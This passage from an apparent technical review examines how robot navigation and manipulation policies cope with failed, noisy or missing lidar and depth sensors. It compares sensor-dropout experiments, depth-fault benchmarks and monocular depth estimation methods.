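FLYNN-LiDAR learned by imitating a conventional planner, and its lidar was always on during training. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi tested it in a simulated 14 × 14 m arena with 20 random obstacles, where the robot had 12 seconds to get within 0.8 m of a random goal. They ran 500 episodes for each combination of working and failed sensors. For comparison, they retrained the original FLYNN, which has no lidar. The last two columns below are calculated with the same subtraction as before.

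| Condition | Lidar on | Lidar off | Built without lidar | Loss of information | Lack of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras working | 96.6% | 83.8% | 95.2% | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| Left camera off | 73.4% | 55.0% | 83.4% | −10.0 | 28.4 |
| Right camera off | 91.6% | 74.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Both cameras off | 64.6% | 45.2% | 53.4% | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Unfamiliar textures | 58.4% | 44.2% | 29.2% | 29.2 | −15.0 |

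With both cameras working, the lidar added almost nothing that the network needed. The 1.4-point difference between the networks trained with and without lidar is not statistically significant. Nearly all of the 12.8-point drop therefore occurred because the first network had not been trained to work without lidar. Collisions followed the same pattern. The robot hit something 2.3 times per episode with its lidar on, 19.3 times with it off, and 2.0 times when it had been trained without lidar.

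The rest of the table is less convincing. With unfamiliar textures, the network whose lidar was switched off after training beat the one built without lidar by 15 points. This advantage may be real. Escontrela and colleagues' robot also benefited from distance data during training, and the lidar may have helped FLYNN-LiDAR learn to see in a way that depends less on texture.

But chance variation in training is at least as likely an explanation, because Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained each network only once. Wang and Chen's original FLYNN scored about 42% on unfamiliar textures, and the retrained copy scored 29.2%. With both cameras off, the original scored about 44% and the copy 53.4%. The two versions also differed in their training and tests, but with gaps this large, a 10-point difference in the table could easily come from something other than the lidar.

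FLYNN-LiDAR also had less training. After a shared set of recorded episodes, it trained on 300 new ones, while the network without lidar trained on 698. This difference may explain some of what looks like lack of preparation.

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi ran three other networks with the same lidar. EfficientNet and MobileNet are convolutional image networks, and SmallWorld is an artificial network about the same size as FLYNN but without the fly's wiring. Only the two convolutional networks were trained with random sensor dropout.

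| Network | Dropout in training | Cameras working, lidar on / off | Cameras off, lidar on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYNN-LiDAR | No | 96.6% / 83.8% | 64.6% / 45.2% |
| SmallWorld | No | 88.8% / 71.4% | 53.0% / 36.2% |
| EfficientNet | Yes | 85.2% / 84.2% | 44.6% / 36.0% |
| MobileNet | Yes | 86.6% / 83.8% | 56.6% / 41.2% |

With working cameras, the networks trained with dropout lost only 1.0 and 2.8 points when the lidar was switched off, against 12.8 and 17.4 for the other two. Dropout may not explain the whole difference. FLYNN-LiDAR and the convolutional networks, EfficientNet and MobileNet, all scored about 84% without lidar, and FLYNN-LiDAR fell further because it had scored higher with lidar.

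Lidar was most useful as a backup for vision. When both cameras failed at the start of an episode, lidar raised FLYNN-LiDAR's success rate by 19.4 percentage points and cut its collisions from 80.5 to 40.1 per episode. In a separate set of 250 episodes per condition, with the lidar on throughout, FLYNN-LiDAR succeeded in 72.4% of episodes if the cameras failed after two seconds and 87.6% if they failed after six. When the cameras cut out for two seconds in every four, it succeeded in 89.6%.

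Wang and Chen reported that conventional networks largely failed without vision, even after training with camera dropout. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi found a much smaller gap between FLYNN-LiDAR and MobileNet. With neither cameras nor lidar, FLYNN-LiDAR scored 45.2%, not significantly better than MobileNet's 41.2%. FLYNN-LiDAR also did 18 points worse without its left camera than without its right, and the researchers could not explain why. The simulated scan had no noise and arrived 50 times a second, so a real lidar might be less useful.

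### Falling back on a planned route

A robot can also keep going without its depth image when another input carries some of the same information. In *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation*, Haro, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that takes a depth image, the goal's position, the robot's own motion and a suggested route of 15 waypoints. A global planner would normally compute this route from a rough map.

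Training did not reward the policy for staying on the route, and many training routes were deliberately bad. Some contained detours, and others had waypoints shifted by up to 1 m, sometimes into obstacles. With a working depth camera, the robot succeeded in 87% of simulated episodes when the route was good and 83% when it was poor. A similar policy given no route also succeeded in 83%.

Haro and colleagues then replaced the depth image with zeros, and the robot followed its waypoints, so the policy evidently did not treat the zeros as a wall directly ahead. The robot reached the goal mainly when the route was short and only slightly distorted. They plot the robot's paths but give no success rate, so it is unknown how much losing depth hurt performance.

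This fallback depends on the map. A route planned around the mapped walls gives the robot some information about where it can walk, but it doesn't account for a chair that someone moved after the map was made.

### Input unlike anything in training

The lack of preparation in these experiments has several possible causes, and navigation studies have done little to separate them. The best evidence comes from simulated robot arms. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (Rasool, Pack and Ahmed, 2026) trained them to pick up a cube using colour and depth images. It tested three image encoders (the part of the network that processes the colour image) and trained eight copies of each policy, which makes its averages more reliable than single runs.

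They switched depth off by setting every pixel to the median distance in that frame and marking it as a valid reading. In a second test, they swapped in a depth image from a different scene. This image is no more useful for finding the cube than the constant one, but it looks like the images the policy saw in training. The table shows the drop in percentage points for policies trained on depth images without holes.

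| Image encoder | Drop with blank depth | Loss of information | Lack of preparation | Drop with another scene's depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.4 | 9.9 | 30.5 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 | 34.9 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 29.8 |
| MoGe-2 | 51.8 | 10.0 | 41.8 | 33.2 |

About three quarters of the drop with blank depth occurs because the policies were not prepared for it. For the ResNet policy, most of that share comes from how unfamiliar the blank image is, since the wrong depth image lowered performance by only 8.1 points and a blank one lowered it by 40.4.

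The other two policies, by contrast, lost about 30 points when given a wrong but realistic depth image, which left them about 20 points below a policy built without depth. Because the image was realistic, unfamiliar input cannot explain the drop. These policies used the distances to guide the arm, so false distances sent it to the wrong place. The subtraction can therefore count reliance on false readings, as well as errors caused by unfamiliar ones, as lack of preparation.

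*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) argues that losing one input reduces a policy's performance only by what that input alone contributed. This is roughly true of Memmel and colleagues' model trained on the random mix, but an unprepared policy can lose several times as much.

### When "off" means "clear"

In FLYNN-LiDAR, filling a missing scan with zeros could mislead the network. The network receives each distance r, in metres, as 1 − r/8, so an obstacle touching the robot gives 1, one at 2 m gives 0.75, and open space out to 8 m gives 0. A scan filled with zeros would therefore be identical to a scan of open space in every direction.

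Mahzarnia and Jamshidi set disabled cameras to zero but do not say what the network receives when the lidar is off. If they used zeros there too, the jump from 2.3 to 19.3 collisions per episode may be partly because the zeros falsely indicated open space. Repeating the test with other values, such as a typical scan from another episode, would be an easy way to check.

Zeros would also give both networks the same inputs, because the 37 bristle neurons receive no direct sensory signal in the original FLYNN. The difference between 83.8% and 95.2% would then have to come from what each network had learned.

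### Why training leans on one sensor

An agent with several sensors may not learn to use them all. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposed that networks with several kinds of input are "greedy" learners, which come to rely on one input and leave the others undertrained. It measured this by comparing a network's accuracy with and without each input.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, explain how this can happen in robot arms that use a camera and proprioception (sensing of the arm's own position). The policy learns by imitation. It combines a contribution from each sensor into a predicted action â, and training reduces the squared difference between â and the correct action a. For any parameter w in the vision part of the network, the slope that training follows is

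∂(â − a)²/∂w = 2(â − a) × ∂â/∂w

The factor (â − a) is the error of the whole policy, so it shrinks no matter which sensor improves the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm should move 10 cm and the untrained policy predicts 0. If proprioception quickly brings the prediction to 9 cm, the error falls from 10 cm to 1 cm. The training signal for the vision part also falls to a tenth, even if vision has learned nothing yet.

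Proprioception is the easier input because it consists of a few numbers that directly follow the arm's motion, while the camera image may change by only a few pixels. But it contains no information about where the object is. When Lu and colleagues added proprioception to vision-only policies, average success over eight simulated tasks fell from about 73% to 63%. On real robots, successes fell from 76 to 52 out of 120 attempts.

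They then slowed the learning of the proprioceptive part at moments when the arm was changing what it was doing, which is when it most needs to locate an object. Average success rose to about 81% in simulation and to 99 of 120 on the real robots with the same sensors, which is good evidence that the way the policies learned caused much of the problem. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) more simply removed proprioception altogether, and raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height of the setup changed.

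Neither study removed a range sensor, but depth could be the easy input in navigation, since it directly provides information that a network has to work out from colour. Memmel and colleagues' results only partly fit this idea. Their model relied heavily on depth, but some of that reliance was justified, because models built on depth alone beat those built on RGB alone by 34 points.

The choice of network matters as well as the sensors. Salimpour and Hazara (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, trained Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, two general-purpose robot models, on the same obstacle-avoidance task in simulation. They built versions of each with different sensors:

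| Model | RGB | RGB and depth | RGB, depth and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| π0.5 | 15% | 30% | 8% |

When Salimpour and Hazara masked the lidar after training, GR00T's performance dropped sharply, and the robot often crashed or stopped early. π0.5 depended more on its cameras and gained nothing from the lidar. The paper reports distances travelled under masking, not success rates, so we cannot work out how much GR00T's success depended on each sensor. Both models learned the task from only 10 demonstrations, and training on more might change which sensor each relies on most.

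### How much the drop can reveal

Switching a sensor off after training measures how much one policy depends on it in one situation, not how much the task requires it. Rasool and colleagues' ResNet policy lost 40 points when depth was switched off, but a policy built without depth was only 10 points worse than the original. Someone who saw only the 40-point drop would greatly overestimate the value of the depth camera.

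A small drop is just as easy to misread, because it can look like robustness. When Rasool and colleagues trained their policies on depth images with realistic holes, blanking the depth lowered the performance of the ResNet and DINOv2 versions by only 4.7 and 2.7 points. These versions had mostly learned to ignore depth and gained no detectable benefit from it.

The drop also depends on which other sensors are working. EfficientNet lost 1.0 point without lidar when its cameras worked and 8.6 points when they did not. MobileNet lost 2.8 and 15.4 points, respectively. A test that removes one sensor at a time can miss the importance of a sensor that matters only when another fails.

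An agent built without the sensor is a useful comparison, but it usually has a smaller network as well. To check whether this matters, Rasool and colleagues trained policies with a constant depth input, which held no information about the scene. Their success differed from that of policies built without depth by −7.1 to +9.1 points, depending on the encoder and task. In a second task, stacking cubes, about half of the apparent benefit of depth came with the extra network parts rather than the distance measurements.

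Switching the sensor off sometimes improves performance. With unfamiliar textures, SmallWorld succeeded in 7.4% of episodes with its lidar on and 26.8% with it off. The lidar was working perfectly and the textures did not affect its readings, so the network had apparently learned to combine lidar and vision in a way that failed when the camera images changed.

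## How much harm does noisy or incomplete range data do?

Errors in range data can be almost harmless, or they can stop an agent from navigating at all. In one benchmark, random noise on the depth image cut one agent's success rate from 50% to 0% and another's only from 55% to 49%. The harm depends on the kind of fault and on how the agent uses the distances, especially whether it builds a map from them.

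### Four depth faults in NavTrust

For the NavTrust benchmark, Jiang and colleagues ran seven existing agents in simulated buildings, first with clean inputs and then with faults. Three of the agents (NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL) use only a colour camera, so the depth results come from the other four. ETPNav follows written instructions, while WMNav, L3MVN and VLFM search for a named type of object. The simulator produces perfect depth images, which the researchers spoiled in four ways:

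- *Gaussian noise* adds a random error to the depth readings, like the jitter of a cheap camera.
- *Missing data* masks out pixels, as glass or a shiny surface might, leaving no distance or one that is far too large.
- *Multipath* imitates stray reflections from corners and glossy surfaces, which make some distances too long.
- *Quantization* rounds the distances to fewer levels, as a robot might do to save bandwidth.

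A setting between 0 and 1 controls the severity of each fault. Jiang and colleagues used 0.5 for the object searches and for RxR, a collection of instruction-following episodes, and 0.6 for R2R, a similar collection with shorter instructions. Neither the paper nor the project page converts these settings into metres or shares of pixels, so it is hard to compare them with a real camera's errors, or to tell whether noise at 0.5 is as severe as missing data at 0.5.

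The table gives success rates, using RxR for ETPNav:

| Depth fault | ETPNav | WMNav | L3MVN | VLFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise | 53% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Missing data | 37% | about 44% | 25% | above 25% |
| Multipath | 53% | 47% | 34% | 27% |
| Quantization | about 52% | 51% | 51% | 49% |

The two figures marked "about" follow from the 87% average retention that Jiang and colleagues report for both ETPNav and WMNav. For VLFM with missing data, they say only that it lost less than L3MVN.

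The most harmful fault differs between agents. L3MVN and VLFM almost always failed under Gaussian noise, while ETPNav lost only 3 points under noise but 19 when data was missing. Averaging over the faults hides these differences. L3MVN's average retention is 56%, even though it almost always failed under noise and lost nothing under quantization.

ETPNav also did much worse on R2R. Quantization alone cut its success rate from 65% to 48%. Its average retention across the four faults was 62%, which implies an average success rate of about 38% under the other three. The higher severity setting may explain the gap, but the episodes also differ. ETPNav's strong result on RxR is therefore not a reliable guide to how it handles bad depth in general.

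### The contrast with colour faults

Faults in the colour image produced nearly the opposite ranking. VLFM, which failed completely with noisy depth, was the most robust of the seven agents to colour faults, with an average retention of 94%. Poor lighting changed its success rate by at most a couple of points. When the colour image randomly went black, L3MVN lost nothing and ETPNav lost 15%, while the three agents without depth lost between 22% and 27%. With low light and sensor noise combined, NaVid lost 29% and PSL 31%.

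Depth therefore protected these agents when the colour image was bad, but it also meant that bad depth data could make them fail. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL do not use depth, so bad depth data cannot affect them.

Jiang and colleagues also ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a real robot in a laboratory. With clean inputs, both reached the goal in 25 steps. Uni-NaVid failed when the colour image was dark and noisy and when it was intermittently black. ETPNav still reached the goal, taking 50 steps with the dark, noisy image and 52 with the intermittently black one. The trial supports the simulated results for colour, but it included no depth faults, so it did not test the results in the table.

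### How one bad depth frame spoils a map and a route

Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to warped occupancy maps. Kojima and Deng (2019), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, describe a hand-coded navigation agent in enough detail to trace an error through such a map. Their agent has four parts: a localizer that estimates its position, a mapper that records obstacles, a planner that finds a route and a controller that chooses the next movement.

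Suppose a robot's camera is 1.5 m above the floor and sees a patch of bare floor 3 m ahead. If the measured distance is 10% too short, the mapper places the point nine tenths of the way along the line of sight, 2.7 m ahead and 15 cm above the floor. If the mapper counts any point more than 10 cm above the floor as an obstacle, it now records one where the floor is empty.

Each map cell has a weight between 0 and 1 that starts at 0. An obstacle point adds 0.5/d to the weight, where d is the point's distance from the camera in metres. Here d is about 3, so the weight rises to about 0.17. Each later reading that shows the cell is free multiplies the weight by 0.9.

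The planner then calculates the cost of moving into a neighbouring cell:

cost = 2000 × weight + 1

The planner assigns a penalty of 1 to a clear cell (1.4 for a diagonal move) and about 330 to the cell with the false obstacle, so it will choose a path across 300 clear cells over one through that cell. If the cell lies in a narrow doorway, the robot will turn back and look for another way into the room.

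The error fades if the robot keeps looking at the doorway. About 34 readings of free space bring the extra cost below 10, and a single good depth image might supply them all. But if the robot has just planned a detour, it may turn away and leave the false obstacle on the map.

Continuous noise has a different effect because new false points keep arriving. If one reading in a hundred at that distance is false, the cell's weight will hover around 0.017, and the penalty for entering it will equal that for crossing about 35 clear cells. Chance differences between neighbouring cells can then bend the route even where nothing blocks it.

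Range errors can also hide a real obstacle, so that the robot drives into it. Kojima and Deng's agent can recover from this because a second mapper marks a cell as blocked after a collision. It has no equivalent check for false obstacles, because the agent avoids them and so never tests whether they are there.

Noise also affects the localizer, which estimates the robot's motion by aligning each set of 3D points with the previous set. If the alignment is wrong, the mapper puts even correct readings in the wrong cells. Localization was a weak point of this agent even with perfect depth. In houses of three to five rooms, the agent succeeded in 77.9% of episodes, compared with 94.1% when the simulator supplied its exact position.

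L3MVN and VLFM explore by heading for frontiers, the borders between mapped free space and unmapped space. Scattered false obstacles could close off real frontiers and create meaningless ones, which is probably why noise stopped both agents. A missing reading does less damage to the map than a false one if the mapper leaves the cell unknown. That would fit L3MVN's results, since it succeeded 25% of the time with missing data and 2% with noise, although the severity of the two faults may not be comparable.

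### Does it matter whether the agent decides from depth alone?

Jiang and colleagues propose that robustness depends on how an agent combines its sensors. ETPNav picks its next waypoints from depth alone, so a bad depth image changes where it can go. WMNav gives a panorama of colour images to a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) and uses depth only to convert the result into positions, so bad depth data should have little influence on its decisions.

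The results only partly support this explanation. On RxR, ETPNav retained 79% of its SPL and WMNav retained 86%, so ETPNav's routes degraded more. ETPNav's poor retention on R2R also fits. But on RxR the two agents retained the same share of their success rate. Under Gaussian noise, ETPNav lost 3 points and WMNav lost 6, the reverse of the expected pattern.

VLFM also uses a vision-language model, but its success rate still fell to zero. The model uses colour to rank the frontiers on VLFM's map as possible destinations, which does not help much if the map is ruined.

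At least two other explanations fit the pattern. ETPNav and WMNav, the two agents that withstood Gaussian noise, are also the two that Jiang and colleagues single out for using panoramic images. A wider view may give them more chances to recover from a bad reading. ETPNav also processes depth with a neural network, which may average out random errors across many pixels but be unable to fill large holes. This would explain why missing data hurt ETPNav more than noise did.

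The benchmark compares whole systems that differ in their models, maps and tasks, so it cannot settle the question. A controlled test would change only one part of one agent, for example by giving ETPNav a waypoint predictor that uses colour, and repeat the same episodes. The scores above are also for agents without special preparation for bad depth, although Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of making ETPNav more robust.

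### A milder test with noise on one pixel

A newer agent seems far less sensitive to depth errors. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-Navigator*, describe TAMP-Nav, in which a vision-language model looks at four colour images covering the full circle and points to the pixel where the robot should go next. The system looks up the depth D at that pixel (u, v) and converts it into a position P in three dimensions:

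P = D(u, v) × K⁻¹[u, v, 1]ᵀ

K is a matrix that describes the camera's optics. A conventional controller then drives the robot to P.

Feng and colleagues tested TAMP-Nav by multiplying the depth at the chosen pixel by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. Its success rate on R2R fell from 66.2% without noise to 65.3% at σ = 0.1 and 63.4% at σ = 0.2. At the highest setting, the average depth error is 16%, or about half a metre for a waypoint 3 m away. TAMP-Nav therefore retained 96% of its success rate, while ETPNav retained 62% of its own on episodes from the same collection.

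The two figures measure very different faults. NavTrust corrupts the depth image, while Feng and colleagues changed only the distance to the waypoint at each decision and left the controller's view of its surroundings intact. The waypoint can therefore be too near or too far, but never in the wrong direction. If the error places it inside a wall or a piece of furniture, the test moves it to the nearest free point. A real robot would have to find that point using the same faulty depth camera. The agent also takes new images before choosing each waypoint, so it can correct an error at the next step.

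The test does show that TAMP-Nav does not need precise distances to its waypoints. Feng and colleagues warn that severe depth errors or a drifting position estimate could do more harm. Their agent succeeded in 60 of 100 trials on a real robot with a depth camera, but they did not vary the quality of the depth data in those trials.

### Learned and classical navigators before 2020

Researchers had already found conflicting evidence on whether learned policies withstand noise better than hand-coded ones. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), Chiang, Faust and colleagues trained policies that convert simulated 64-beam lidar scans directly into speed and turning commands. They compared these with two classical methods, one that treats obstacles as repelling forces and one that scores possible movements partly by their distance from obstacles.

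In buildings with 20 moving obstacles, the learned policies kept working with a noise level of 1 m, more than three times the robot's radius. The two classical methods did much worse as the noise grew, because they calculate their movements directly from the measured clearance. The learned policies had an advantage because they had trained with 0.3 m of noise. They also received several recent scans at a time, which would let them average out some of the errors.

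Kojima and Deng also found that learned agents lost less. They replaced the true depth images with ones that a neural network estimated from colour, and compared their hand-coded agent with UNREAL, an agent trained by reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Houses | True depth | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | 2 rooms | 74.2% | 11.4% |
| Hand-coded | 3–5 rooms | 76.0% | 0.9% |
| UNREAL | 2 rooms | 47.8% | 40.8% |
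| UNREAL | 3–5 rooms | 17.7% | 13.7% |

Even with perfect depth, about two thirds of UNREAL's forward movements ended in a collision, so poor depth data could do it less harm. UNREAL also apparently made little use of depth, since in a separate set of the larger houses, a version that used only colour scored 16.7%, only 3.5 points less than the depth version.

Kojima and Deng's second comparison is more convincing because the two agents performed almost equally well with clean depth. CMP, a network with a learned mapper and planner, succeeded in 78.8% of its episodes, and a hand-coded agent in 82.8%. Both got worse as soon as Gaussian noise was added, but CMP levelled off while the hand-coded agent kept falling, and at one noise level CMP led by more than 35 points. The simulator gave both agents their exact position, so localization errors cannot explain the gap.

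Savva and colleagues found the opposite under mild noise. They tested their depth-only Habitat agent, without retraining it, against a classical SLAM system, which builds a map while tracking its own location. The noise lowered the learned agent's SPL by 0.13 and the SLAM system's by only 0.02, although the learned agent still scored higher. Under heavier noise, the learned agent's SPL fell to 0.12 and the SLAM system failed catastrophically.

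The noise levels printed for this experiment look wrong, because the first test has σ = 0.4 and the second "increases" σ to 0.1. Savva and colleagues' conference supplement contains the same numbers. The first value may be a misprint for 0.04, but only the original code or the researchers could confirm that. The noise applies to inverse depth (1/z), so the error in metres is roughly z²σ if the unit is inverse metres. At 2 m, that gives an error of 0.16 m for σ = 0.04, 0.4 m for 0.1 and 1.6 m for 0.4. An agent trained without noise seems unlikely to lose only 0.13 SPL with errors of 1.6 m.

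Even the smallest of these σ values is much larger than the matching noise in a real stereo camera. On a D455, for example, a disparity error of 0.1 pixel corresponds to a σ of about 0.0016.

Differences in training and design probably explain much of the conflict. Chiang and colleagues trained their policies with noise, while Savva and colleagues trained their agent without it. The SLAM system also used the colour image, while Kojima and Deng's hand-coded agent in the houses located itself using depth. These results are therefore weak evidence about learned and classical methods in general. Many newer agents, including VLFM, combine the two by attaching a large pretrained model to a conventional map, but in NavTrust the noise still reached the map.

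### Is wrong data worse than none?

For some agents, noisy depth is worse than never having had a depth sensor. The Habitat agent scored 0.12 SPL under heavy noise, far below the 0.42 that the blind agent scored with no images. The scores come from different sets of buildings, but the noisy test had slightly shorter routes on average, so the difference in episodes is unlikely to explain the gap.

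Chattopadhyay and colleagues provide a closer comparison. In a small additional test, they gave their RGB-D agent depth images with noise modelled on a real structured-light camera. The table shows how often it reached a given coordinate, next to the agent built on RGB alone:

| Colour image | RGB-D, clean depth | RGB-D, noisy depth | Built on RGB alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 85.3% | 98.8% |
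| Low light | 99.5% | 77.9% | 94.4% |
| Speckle noise | 98.7% | 75.1% | 66.7% |

With a clean or dark colour image, the agent with noisy depth did 13 to 17 points worse than the RGB agent, which never had depth. With speckle noise on the colour image, the agent with noisy depth did 8 points better than the RGB agent's average over three test runs. Noisy depth can therefore still help when the colour image is noisy too.

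In the same test, noise also made depth a less effective backup. Low light did not hurt the RGB-D agent when its depth was clean, but it lowered the agent's score by 7 points when the depth was noisy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw a similar change in Occupancy Anticipation, the map-based agent that won the 2020 Habitat Challenge. Without sensor or motor noise, spatter on the lens did not reduce its success rate. Under the challenge's conditions, which included noisy depth and imprecise motors, spatter cut success from 65.9% to 41.6%. The two tests used differently trained versions of the agent, so depth noise is only one possible cause of the difference.

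All of these comparisons use a separate agent that had learned to navigate without depth, so they don't show what would happen if a robot with a noisy depth camera switched it off. An agent that relies on depth might do even worse without it, as Memmel and colleagues' model did when its success rate fell to 26.1%. In Rasool and colleagues' tests on robot arms, depth images from the wrong scene did less harm than blank ones for all three policies. Sawant and colleagues tested their drone with patches missing from its depth image, but that test doesn't compare wrong data with no data.

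The missing experiment would run one trained navigation agent through the same episodes with clean depth, several levels of noisy depth, and no depth, and compare it with a matching agent built without depth. Memmel and colleagues' transformer would suit this test because it needs no filler value when depth is removed. The results would show how noisy depth data must become before a robot would do better ignoring it.

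## Can a camera replace the missing distances?

A single camera can supply much of what a range sensor measures, but it needs outside information to determine the scene's scale. In one recent test, replacing true depth with depth estimated from colour images lowered a navigation agent's success rate by less than one percentage point. But in front of a bare wall or an empty table, the same kind of estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or more. An agent trained on RGB alone has to learn about distance from its navigation task. The methods below provide distance information explicitly, as an estimated depth image, a map of the visible floor, or features trained to match real depth.

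### What one camera can tell

A camera records directions, not distances. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead of it appears at a distance u from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels:

u = fX / Z

Doubling both X and Z leaves u unchanged, so a chair 2 m away produces the same image as a copy twice as large 4 m away. Moving the camera doesn't help by itself, because a camera that moves twice as fast through a room twice as large records the same video. Because of this scale ambiguity, images alone can reveal the shape of a scene but not its size.

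One known length is enough to remove the ambiguity. It can be the camera's height above the floor, the width of a familiar object, or the distance the robot has just driven, measured from its wheel rotations. A stereo camera has one built in, the baseline between its two lenses.

Some useful quantities don't depend on scale at all. An object of width S at distance Z covers an angle of about θ = S/Z radians. If the robot approaches it at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of θ̇ = Sv/Z². Dividing one by the other cancels the unknown width and gives the time to contact, τ:

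τ = θ / θ̇ = Z / v

For example, an object 1 m wide and 10 m away covers 0.1 radians. If the robot approaches at 2 m/s, the angle grows by 0.02 radians per second, so contact is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5 seconds away. An object 2 m wide, 20 m away and approached at 4 m/s gives the same angle and growth rate, so contact is also 5 seconds away. If the object is stationary, a robot that knows its own speed can also calculate the distance, since 2 m/s × 5 s = 10 m.

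This growth is hard to measure accurately. With a focal length of 640 pixels, the object in the example is 64 pixels wide and widens by about 1.3 pixels in a tenth of a second. A quarter-pixel error in that growth could put the estimated time to contact anywhere between 4.2 and 6.2 seconds instead of 5. At 20 m, the object widens by only 0.3 pixels in the same time, and the same error could give an estimate anywhere from about 6 to 46 seconds instead of 10. Comparing images further apart in time reduces the error but delays the warning. A robot that is standing still can't estimate time to contact with a stationary object, because the object's image doesn't grow.

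### How a network estimates depth from one image

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance to each point in a single camera image. A network trained on many images with known distances learns how large doors, cars and chairs usually are, and how floors and walls recede. *Relative* depth models predict only the shape of the scene, while *metric* models also predict its scale in metres.

Focal length creates another ambiguity for metric models, because a near object seen through a wide-angle lens can look the same as a distant one seen through a long lens. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) handles this in two steps. The network, developed at Apple, first predicts inverse depth normalised by focal length, essentially the ratio f/Z, where Z is depth. The software then combines this ratio with the focal length to get Z.

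Suppose a door is 0.9 m wide and covers 144 pixels. The ratio of focal length to distance, f/Z, is then 144 / 0.9 = 160 pixels per metre, whatever the lens. The door is 4 m away if the focal length is 640 pixels and 8 m away if it is 1,280 pixels. When the focal length is unknown, a second network estimates it. Its estimates were within 25% of the true value for 88.6% of test photographs, compared with 71.7% for the first Depth Pro. A robot's builders can avoid this error by calibrating the camera once.

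The usual accuracy measure is the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The table gives Hu and colleagues' measurements of this share for Depth Pro 2 and two models from 2025. The last column gives the result for Depth Pro 2 when it must also estimate the focal length.

| Test images | MoGe-2 | UniK3D | Depth Pro 2 | Depth Pro 2, focal length estimated |
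|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 91.5% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| ETH3D (indoors and outdoors) | 92.1% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 91.8% |
| iBims (indoors) | 89.0% | 95.3% | 94.4% | 86.6% |
| HAMMER (tabletops) | 75.3% | 58.1% | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| DIODE (indoors and outdoors) | 67.2% | 72.2% | 74.2% | 69.2% |
| Booster (indoors) | 57.7% | 73.5% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

These scores are less impressive for a robot than they look, because a factor of 1.25 allows an object 4 m away to appear anywhere from 3.2 to 5 m away. The best stereo camera that Rustler and colleagues tested stayed within 3 cm at that distance.

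A robot building a map also needs consistent distance estimates from one image to the next. If the scale changes by 10% between two images, a wall 4 m away appears on the map twice, 40 cm apart. Depth Pro 2 processes several frames together, and its training penalises inconsistent depth estimates across them. On two sets of rendered video, its jitter scores were 1.39 and 0.86, compared with 11.26 and 8.99 for the first Depth Pro.

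The largest version, which produced the scores in the table, is also slow. It processes 8 full-HD frames a second on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, so a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 25 cm between frames. The robot's onboard computer would be much slower. The smallest version reaches 53 frames a second on the B200.

### Most of the error is in the scale

A model with a good average score can still fail badly on some images. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, ran 11 metric depth models, not including Depth Pro 2, on 4,406 everyday images. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had estimated depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The lowest failure rate was 7.7%, for MoGe-3 when it received the true focal length. Without it, the same model failed on 23.8% of images.

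In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong. Multiplying the whole depth image by the ideal correction factor rescued 98.3% of the failed images. That is an upper limit, because the researchers calculated the factor from the true depth, which a robot does not have.

The models failed most often when the image contained few things of known size. One test set, HAMMER, includes pairs of images that a robot arm took from the same position, one with objects on a table and one with the table empty. On average, the models failed on 30% of the images with objects and 49% of those without. All 11 models failed on ten of the empty-table images, and on those ten MoGe-2 overestimated the distance by a factor of 1.6 to 4.0. Overestimates are more dangerous for a robot than underestimates because they make a nearby surface look far away.

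More texture did not necessarily help. When Jiang, Luo and colleagues tested the models on recordings of boards covered with posters, almost all the models underestimated the distance, typically by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3. A poster can be any size, so even a detailed one may lead a model to the wrong scale. The recordings with and without posters were made separately, so other differences between them may have contributed.

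Comparing several models' answers would not reliably catch these errors, because on images that most models failed, an average of 92% of the failing models erred in the same direction. Depth Pro 2's much higher score on HAMMER suggests that newer models can do better on such scenes, but Hu and colleagues report no failure rates, so it is unclear how many severe errors remain.

### Setting the scale from the floor

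A ground robot usually knows how high its camera is, and that is enough to fix the scale. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LG-VLN*, use this in an agent that follows written instructions with one colour camera. A network called VGGT estimates depth and the camera's own movement from the images, but in arbitrary units. The agent first turns through a full circle, fits a plane to the floor in each view, and calculates

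scale = real camera height / estimated camera height

If the camera is 1.25 m above the floor and the network estimates that height as 0.5 units, one unit is 2.5 m, so a wall at 1.6 units is 4 m away. The method takes the median of this scale over the usable views and keeps it for the rest of the journey.

The agent also uses its own movement to check the map. If it commands a step forward but the images show much less movement than expected, it marks the space ahead as possibly blocked. This can correct an error in the estimated depth, but only after the robot has hit something.

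Zhao and colleagues tested the agent in 550 simulated episodes, and repeated them with the simulator's true depth and position:

| Depth | Position | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 24.9% | 0.177 |
| Estimated | True | 24.2% | 0.152 |
| Estimated | Estimated | 21.3% | 0.121 |

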